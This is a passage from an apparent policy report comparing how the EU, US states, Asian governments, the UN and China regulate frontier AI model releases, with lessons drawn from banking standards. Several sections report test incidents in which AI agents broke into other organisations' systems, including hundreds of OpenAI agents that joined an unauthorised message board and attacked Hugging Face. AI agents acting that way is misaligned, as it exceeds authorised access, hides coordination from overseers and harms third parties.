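The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the intervening year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission says these remain its "first tool of choice", but it can now enforce the duties if dialogue fails.

The European Commission can require a company to provide information and documents, and demand access to a model to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce it. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act also allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls all of these measures "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to €15 million or 3%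 of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Article 93 also allows the AI Office to open a structured dialogue with a developer before requesting measures. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision and close the case. Suppose Helix promises to withhold its model's hacking abilities from new customers until it has checked who they are. Once the Commission accepts the promise in a decision, Helix has to keep it even if a rival releases a similar model.

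These powers have two practical limits. A recall has little effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Although the Commission can keep a model out of the EU, it can't make a company offer one there. When the US directive cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 in June, no provision of the AI Act could have made Anthropic supply it.

### What the Commission has done with them

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. His firm represents developers in the EU, so he saw the process from their side. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents in order.

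Virkkunen confirmed the requests two days later. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some later accounts combined the two groups, making the safety inquiry look larger than it was. A company that doesn't answer receives a second request and then risks a fine.

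By then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

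In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays from the Euronews report that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. This legal power differs in practice from a forum's reporting scheme, because the AI Office can reject a company's answer as inadequate, while the OECD publishes whatever a company writes in its Hiroshima report.

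No public decision by the Commission has delayed, restricted or reversed a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten days after the first requests went out, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The requests may have made the companies more careful, but neither company has publicly said that it changed a launch because of them.

The investigation also depends on whether the Act covers models before their release, which is legally unsettled. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) also describes the exemption as a structural gap, because lawmakers wrote the Act with finished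 products in mind.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act applies before launch day. Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale, and a developer must notify the Commission before training passes the threshold if it knows that it will. These provisions would make little sense if the Act applied only from launch. But they are duties for models that companies intend to sell, so the argument against the exemption is weaker for a model that a company builds only for its own use. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter, and until it does, the AI Office's power to act before a release is less certain than its power to act afterwards.

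Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team, Soares reports. The experts who led work on the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in that team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. It also faces pressure from Washington. After the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price". A recall of an American model would very likely provoke a stronger reaction.

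### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not its rules for frontier models. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were postponed to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

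The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to a lack of readiness among technical standards and national authorities. That problem mattered less for frontier models, which have a single regulator in Brussels and the code of practice in place of a standard. While the amendment was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on schedule.

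### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. This total includes computing used for later retraining, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

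New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that signed | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; a few duties for smaller ones | Large developers, with similar thresholds |
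| Safety framework | Publish by February 2025 | Publish, follow and review every year | Publish and follow |
| At release | Report on capabilities and risks, with no date | Publish a transparency report before or at release | Publish a transparency report before or at release |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
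| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Holding a model back | Promise not to release if risks stay above the company's limit | No general duty | No general duty |

These laws are the best example of a legislature turning a voluntary commitment into a legal requirement. Even a large developer that did not sign the Seoul commitments must publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after launch.

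Neither state made the promise to hold back a dangerous model a general legal duty, although legislators in both tried. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban and fines of up to $30 million when the legislature passed it, but the changes agreed with Hochul removed both.

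SB 53 has an indirect substitute. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, so if Helix commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold and then releases one, California's attorney general can sue. Helix can avoid this by promising less. It may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company with an ambitious safety policy has some incentive to keep it separate from the framework that the state can enforce, and OpenAI already has two separate documents.

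In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California legislature credits leading developers with voluntarily adopting safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but says their reporting was not consistent or complete enough to protect the public. It does not credit the Seoul summit. Hochul presented the New York law as building on California's. The documented influence therefore runs from company policies to California's law and then to New York's.

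In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress was still considering rules for frontier AI in September 2026. Huxiu's commentary that month treated SB 53 as current law and described Illinois as going further by imposing duties when a model is developed, as well as when it is released.

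### South Korea and Japan

The two Asian countries that led forum processes have written much weaker rules for releases than the EU has.

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the models it covers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, keep a system for responding to safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. These duties apply only to models that meet all of several criteria in the implementing decree, including training with at least 10²⁶ operations. Officials said when the act took effect that no existing model did.

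A developer doesn't need permission to release a model in South Korea. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it, which could in principle interrupt a release. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large foreign developer, concerns such as its reputation and its Korean customers would be stronger reasons to obey than the fine.

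Hosting the summit had a clearer effect on South Korea's capacity to test models. In the Seoul Declaration, governments supported efforts "to create or expand AI safety institutes". It would have been awkward for the host to endorse such institutes without having one, and South Korea opened its own that November. The Basic Act gives the institute a legal basis. The declaration also backed the Hiroshima code and took note of the companies' commitments, but the Basic Act does not make those commitments binding.

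Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, contains no penalties for developers. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. Under the act, the government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but it can't stop a release.

The Hiroshima process shaped Japanese guidance. The government's guidelines for businesses, published in April 2024, ask developers of advanced systems to follow the Hiroshima code, and the 2025 law requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Japan launched the process in 2023, but in 2025 its own companies still had no enforceable duty to follow the code. The government chose not to impose one because it wanted more investment in AI and believed that existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, could deal with most harms.

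### One model under all these laws

Suppose that Helix, a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue, has signed the EU code. On 1 December 2026, it learns that the model it is training will pass both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. It plans to release the model in all these places on 1 March 2027.

| Deadline | What Helix owes | To whom | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Notice that the model will pass the EU threshold | European Commission | AI Act |
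| 12 January 2027, if it gives notice on the last day | A confirmed safety framework | AI Office, which receives a copy within five business days | EU code |
| Before release | A full assessment of systemic risks | Helix itself | AI Act and EU code |
| By 1 March 2027 | A Model Report | AI Office | EU code |
| By 1 March 2027 | A transparency report, alongside its published framework | The public | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
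| Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | A summary of catastrophic risks from its own internal use of models | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |
| No fixed date before release | The results of its risk management, if the model meets the Korean criteria | South Korea's science ministry | AI Basic Act |
| None | Cooperation with government policy | Japanese government | AI Promotion Act |

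Much of this paperwork overlaps. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could write a single framework, drawing mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53 and the companies' existing policies. Helix could send such a framework to Brussels and publish a version of it for California and New York.

None of these rules requires Helix to wait for regulators to respond. It can meet every deadline and release the model on 1 March, even if an EU official reads the Model Report that day and is alarmed by it. After release, the EU has the strongest powers, because the Commission can demand access to the model and ask Helix to restrict or withdraw it. California and New York can seek penalties if Helix misled the public or broke its own framework.

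Further reporting deadlines apply if something goes wrong. If Helix discovers on 10 March that its model has shut down part of a power grid, and hospital patients are in immediate danger, it has 24 hours to alert the authorities under California's law. It has two days under the EU code's deadline for serious disruptions of critical infrastructure, and 72 hours under New York's law.

### Whether these laws would exist without the forums

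Most of these laws would probably have been passed without the international forums. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models, in June 2023, more than four months before the G7 leaders agreed the Hiroshima code. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and later wrote SB 53. A South Korean parliamentary subcommittee approved a combined AI bill in February 2023, before either the G7 process or the summit series had begun.

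Governments can even use voluntary codes to argue against legislation. In November 2023, a few weeks after the Hiroshima code appeared, France, Germany and Italy urged the EU to let foundation model developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead of imposing the binding duties that Parliament wanted. They mostly lost, though the EU's code of practice gave companies part of what the three governments had asked for.

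The evidence that the forums influenced the AI Act is stronger for some of its contents. Parliament's 2023 text did not have a separate tier for models with systemic risk. Negotiators added that tier in the final months of 2023, when the G7's Hiroshima list of dangers was new, and a nearly identical list ended up in the Act's recitals. Without the G7, negotiators would still have needed a list, and would probably have taken one from researchers or the companies. The details might have differed, but it would almost certainly have included hacking and biological weapons.

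The Seoul summit's contribution is harder to separate from that of the companies. Three companies had published frameworks before the summit, so lawmakers could have copied the idea directly from them. But three companies' policies are a weak basis for calling something an industry practice. By the time California's legislature described publishing frameworks that way, in September 2025, nine more Seoul signatories had them, most written to meet the summit's deadline. A large developer would then have had difficulty telling legislators that publishing one was impossible or too expensive.

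## The United Nations, China and the call for an international body

Laws made in the European Union, California or South Korea apply only within those jurisdictions, and most countries have no say in them. The United Nations has 193 member states, including the United States and China, and in 2026 three of its bodies took up frontier AI. A scientific panel assessed the dangers, a forum called the Global Dialogue discussed them, and the Security Council, which can order governments to act, heard from the heads of AI companies. None of the three tests models or has authority over the companies that build them.

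### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the report, policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The problem is worst with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

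The panel made no policy recommendations. The co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its work, and the General Assembly had asked for a report that was relevant to policy without prescribing it. If the panel found that tests before release often miss dangerous abilities, for example, it could publish that but would leave governments to decide whether to require longer tests. Making no recommendations probably helps keep 193 governments willing to receive the report, but it also lets a government welcome the findings without changing its policies.

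The panel reports annually, which is slow for an industry that releases several models a year, but it can make statements between reports. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a Future of Life Institute statement (Aguirre, 2026), says the panel warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling". The panel was responding to the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It also plans a short brief on how well different governance instruments work, which could be more useful than the main report to an official choosing between a voluntary code and a law.

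The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July, also in Geneva. Every UN member could take part, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its four themes were safe, secure and trustworthy AI; the opportunities AI offers; the gap between rich and poor countries; and human rights and oversight.

Six months of consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computers, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. For a government whose hospitals and universities can't get the best models, too little release is a more urgent problem than too much, and a forum open to everyone will reflect that priority.

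The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues summarised a policy dialogue in which some participants called the Geneva session the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules for companies. At its second session, in New York in May 2027, governments could at most agree on priorities that a national legislature might later take up.

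### Company chiefs before the Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that could make a rule on model releases legally binding. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can impose duties on every member state. It did this in 2004, when it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. It could in principle require them to control the most dangerous AI models in the same way. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto it.

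At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China did not want AI to turn into a "runaway horse", while the United States spoke out against its use for censorship or repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. At an open debate in September 2025, speakers called AI a "double-edged sword", the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* reported.

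On 23 September 2026, the Council heard from people who build and distribute the models. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed the planned speakers in order as Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and then, by remote link, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Altman argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Altman and Amodei both said that their companies had slowed deployments for safety reasons, but that voluntary restraint would not be enough (*AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, Swartz, 2026).

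That last statement matters for the promises companies made at Seoul. Both companies have since made their release policies depend partly on what rivals do, and here their chief executives told governments that restraint by companies can't last. The speakers' requests were milder than their warnings. In Aguirre's account, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, all of which a company could support without delaying its next model.

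The Council is not publicly known to have decided anything. Aguirre's summary, published the next day, lists the speeches but no resolution or joint statement. A binding resolution was very unlikely because President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before the Council met that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

### The call for control of frontier models

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short appeal that goes further than anything the UN bodies produced. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had explained his reasoning to the news agency NTB the week before, saying that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

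The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands.

| Demand | Who would have to act | What the leaders left open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks | Companies | Who makes the testing mandatory, and what follows a bad result |
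| Common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to trusted evaluation in every region | Governments and regional organisations | Any deadline, and who would collect the reports |
| An international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | UN members, who should "explore" it | Where the thresholds lie, who reports a crossing, and what states could then do |

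The leaders ask companies to put "mandatory" testing into their own protocols, which is weaker than a legal requirement. A company can make a test compulsory for its staff without owing it to anyone else. Only a law can make the test compulsory for the company itself. The signatories' governments could propose such laws, but the signatories did not promise that they would.

The third demand is the most original. Suppose Helix finds on a Monday that its new model has crossed a threshold for hacking, and plans to launch it on Friday. For the institution to affect the launch, Helix or its government has to report the result, officials have to confirm it, and states have to meet, all before Friday. The meeting would not stop the launch, since a government with power over Helix would still have to act. It could still help, because Helix would find it harder to refuse thirty governments asking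 for the same delay than to refuse Arvonia alone.

A rule requiring testing before deployment would not have prevented the incident that did most to prompt the call, an attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal security tests. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had joined an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had not switched on all the protections of its public products for these tests. Shared incident reports might have helped other companies secure their own tests, though OpenAI disclosed its part within two days of stopping the work.

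### Who signed, and what they did next

Reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because the call remained open. The version that Finland published on 21 September has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because two of the names are Finnish (the president and the prime minister) and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives the figure as 20. Aguirre's "22 countries" probably counts the names.

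| Date in 2026 | Countries, besides the Commission president |
|---|---|
| 21 September | 20, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates |
| 22 September | 21 |
| 25 September | 26, including France, which joined on 23 September |

In the latest of these counts, Perspektif notes that von der Leyen's signature does not commit every EU country, and that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland had still not signed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Japan and India had not signed by 22 September either. The British absence is curious, given the prime minister's own plan for a Manchester Compact on AI safety.

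No signatory is publicly known to have changed its own rules on releasing models because of the call. The EU has the strongest powers among the signatories, but those come from the AI Act and took effect in August. Norway, which led the call, signed a statement with Britain on 12 November, and the two countries plan to share good practice on testing and knowledge about what advanced systems can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations, and it contains no rule on releases. It may give Norwegian officials better information about the next model, but the ministers present it as an extension of a 2024 partnership, not as a response to the call.

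The first six governments listed under November's Paris Declaration had all backed the September call. In September they wanted mandatory testing before deployment. Seven weeks later, in the text the Élysée published, they settled for outside evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. The difference is probably due in large part to companies signing the Paris text but not the September one. Governments could ask for more in September because they did not need the companies' agreement.

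### China's checks before a public launch

China did not sign the call, but it already requires an official check before a chatbot reaches the public, which none of the summits has achieved. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

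The company does much of the testing itself. Under a technical document from February 2024, replaced in 2025 by a national standard with a similar structure, the company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to breaches of privacy. It draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, where officials can run their own tests before the file goes to Beijing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

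The filing requirement is a national release decision, because officials can order a company that launches without filing to suspend its service. But they mainly check what the model will say, since most of the 31 risks concern content rather than capabilities. A model could therefore pass easily and still be very good at breaking into networks.

The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API, and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. They do not mention downloadable weights. A company such as DeepSeek therefore has to file its chatbot, but has no clear duty to file before it publishes the weights of the same model. The 2024 document provides an indirect check within China by requiring Chinese firms that build a public service on someone else's model to use one already on file.

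New export controls could partly close that gap. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. Under the proposal, described in AsiaOne's October 2026 report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API. Anything developers have already made public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure.

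| How the model reaches users | Registration rules | Draft export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or API serving the public in mainland China | Assessment and filing before launch | Not an export |
| Website, app or API for users abroad only | Exempt | Not covered |
| Restricted model running on computers abroad | Exempt | Licence |
| New weights for anyone to download | No clear duty | Simplified licence, if the model uses a listed technology |
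| Weights that are already public | No clear duty | Exempt |

If the ministry keeps the fourth row, Chinese officials would be able to stop an open-weight release before it becomes irreversible. Neither the US framework of August 2026 nor the Korean law gives officials that power. How strict the Chinese control would be depends on the final list and on how quickly officials grant the simplified licences. The ministry has said most AI technology will remain free to export. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

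Little of this comes from international texts. The registration rules were issued in July 2023, before the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley summit, so neither can explain them. The technical document of February 2024 is more likely to reflect them. Under it, companies should watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. The list resembles the one in the Hiroshima code, and the document appeared four months after China signed the Bletchley declaration. But researchers everywhere knew of these dangers by then, and the document sets no test or pass mark for them. The export controls look most like American ones, which also restrict who abroad may receive a technology.

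Companies borrowed most closely from the forums. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments through an industry alliance. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that they resemble the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul text, so a forum's ideas may influence companies that have not signed its commitments.

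### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies later that year. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will probably be based.

Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. Its remit on safety is much less clear. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation that lists "security governance" as one of eight areas, alongside computing and open ecosystems. The plan doesn't define what the organisation may do, and nothing made public so far gives the organisation the power to test a model, set a threshold or ask for its release to be delayed.

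It could still affect releases in the other direction. It would probably attract poorer countries by offering access to Chinese models, many of them open-weight, and the computers to run them. Spreading those models would make it harder to recall them later. The organisation might also be a good place to agree on tests, because Chinese developers have reasons to listen to it that they don't have with a G7 code. A Chinese research academy has already taken a step of this kind by launching an initiative in Geneva in July for organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models.

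At a June summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement that favours growth from AI. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica that month and signed the call for control in September. Governments can support both because neither text yet requires anything that the other would forbid.

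### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An understanding between the American and Chinese governments would affect model releases more than any of these texts, because together the two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading developers. Officials from the two countries held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement has no bearing on which models companies sell or publish.

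The subject rose to the top of the agenda in 2026. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 14 September 2026) attributes this to concern about catastrophic risks ahead of a meeting between the two presidents. The headline also includes advice not to count them out.

China and the United States have shown little sign of a shared approach since then. BNN Bloomberg's report on 23 September described them as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. Five days later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States opposes international oversight within a UN framework, while China does not. Neither government has cited any understanding the presidents may have reached about AI in a decision on a model.

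China gives up little by supporting UN oversight while an American veto makes such oversight unlikely. Its position would be easier to judge if it made a concrete offer, such as letting foreign testers examine a Chinese model before its weights go online.

### Whether universal membership is an advantage

Supporters of the UN route argue that everyone should have a say in a model's release because everyone lives with the consequences. The events of 2026 give them a strong case. The American directive in June cut off people around the world whose governments had no part in the decision. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the White House accord in September turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy without involving the governments of the Global South. A standard that 193 countries had accepted would also be harder to dismiss as one bloc's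 attempt to protect its own industry.

Critics usually object that international bodies can't affect releases unless the main developers' governments take part. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The 26 countries that backed the September call can agree on a threshold, but most of the models that might cross it will come from companies in other countries.

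The objection applies more to the September call than to the UN, because both governments belong to the Global Dialogue and sit on the Security Council. The UN's membership gives its texts legitimacy, but they tend to be weak because either government can attend and then decline to act. A universal body also has to serve members that want faster access to AI, and in Geneva they outnumbered the governments whose first concern was safety.

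A country can influence a release without being home to the developer. The EU has power over American companies because they want to sell in Europe. The call's other signatories, which include Australia, Canada, Singapore and Türkiye, are also markets. If they all made independent testing a condition of sale, a company would need to have its model tested or lose those customers, whatever the US and Chinese governments thought. Aguirre proposes similar national measures, including requiring licences before development and release and excluding companies from the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements.

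This would not work for open-weight models, which people in those countries could download from elsewhere. Companies might also launch late or not at all in smaller markets, and a country like Arvonia, which has asked for years to be included, would be shutting itself out. It would also risk a dispute with the United States, like the one the EU already has over its fines. None of the signatories has begun, although they could do so without a new institution or anyone's permission.

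## How voluntary financial standards gained force, and proposals to do the same for AI

Countries have before now used access to their markets to spread voluntary standards, most successfully in finance. Bank supervisors around the world enforce capital rules set by a committee with no legal authority, and governments rewrite their money-laundering laws to satisfy a task force that can't order them to. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) presents both as models for AI.

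That commentary wrongly credits G7 leaders with creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of wealthy countries, created it at the end of 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt left banks abroad unpaid. The mistake matters because it suggests that leaders can create such a committee at a summit. The Basel Committee's members came from institutions that already dealt with banks at home, and they had worked together for over 30 years before 2008. Most governments have no equivalent supervisor of AI developers to send to such a committee.

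### From a committee in Basel to a bank's accounts

The committee's main rules concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under Basel III, the package agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank's common equity must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs €4.5 billion of common equity, plus €2.5 billion if it wants to pay dividends freely.

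The 4.5% capital minimum does not bind banks until a legislature or regulator enacts it. The EU did so in a regulation that has applied since January 2014. A European bank that falls below the minimum is breaking EU law, and its supervisor can make it raise money or, in the end, take away its licence.

Members also review each other's rules and publish grades. In December 2014, reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because it had exempted some derivatives. The EU kept exemptions for derivatives anyway, and the committee had no way to punish it.

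Compliance with the core rules is still good, and all 27 member jurisdictions had them in force by 2015. Members have been slower to adopt the last part of the package. They had agreed to start applying it in January 2023, but the EU began in 2025, and American regulators did not publish their first proposal until July 2023.

The United States and Britain were able to start the process that led to the original agreement because other countries' banks needed access to their markets. In January 1987, the two governments agreed on common capital rules, and foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet those rules to operate in New York and London. Japan and the other members then negotiated seriously, and the committee agreed on its first international capital minimum, 8%, in July 1988.

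### How a list changes national law

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force at its Paris summit in 1989. The task force's 40 recommendations to countries include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Assessors from other countries visit, grade the laws and judge whether they work. A country that does badly gets time to improve, and if it fails to, the task force can put it on a public list.

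The task force put Pakistan on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring in June 2018. Foreign banks, whose regulators expect them to take care with risky countries, then had reason to check Pakistani customers and payments more closely. These checks cost money, and a bank may decide the business isn't worth it. Pakistan passed new laws and completed two action plans totaling 34 items, and the task force removed it from the list in October 2022.

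*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimates that gray-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The exact figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, but governments clearly want to avoid being listed.

Countries have been better at passing laws than at using them. The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012. About half had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only about one in ten used them effectively.

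The task force has also put pressure on governments that had no part in writing its standards. In June 2000, it published its first list of uncooperative countries, which included 15 non-members, among them Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands. It had removed every country from that list by October 2006. The pressure can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, such as migrants who have to pay more to send money home or can't find a bank willing to handle the transfer.

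### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Four conditions help to explain why these standards worked, and frontier AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | Banking | Money laundering | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulators with legal powers | Supervisors license banks | Regulators can fine banks | The EU has a regulator; the US has export controls but no licensing |
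| Measurable rules | 4.5% of risk-weighted assets | Grades on 40 recommendations | Computing power is countable, but danger is much harder to measure |
| Peer review | Members grade each other's rules | Assessors from other countries | Testing institutes compare methods but don't grade governments |
| A penalty for outsiders | Difficulty operating in major markets | Costlier payments and less investment | Chips, models and markets could serve, but no common standard is attached to them |

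Measurement is the hardest of these to fix. Banks share accounting rules and decades of data on losses, even when they disagree about how risky a loan is, whereas an AI test can go out of date within months. The British institute had to build a harder simulated network in 2026 after models beat its earlier one, and OpenAI's next models broke into the harder one too.

A standard for open-weight models also differs from the Basel rules in timing, because it has to work before release. The Basel rules rely largely on correcting banks already in business. A bank that falls short of capital can often raise more the following month, so a supervisor who notices the shortfall late can still help.

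The penalty is the most promising condition for AI, because American chips and models are at least as hard to replace as a New York banking licence was in 1987. But the US government, which controls access to them, has declined to make that access depend on meeting an international standard.

### What the company chiefs propose

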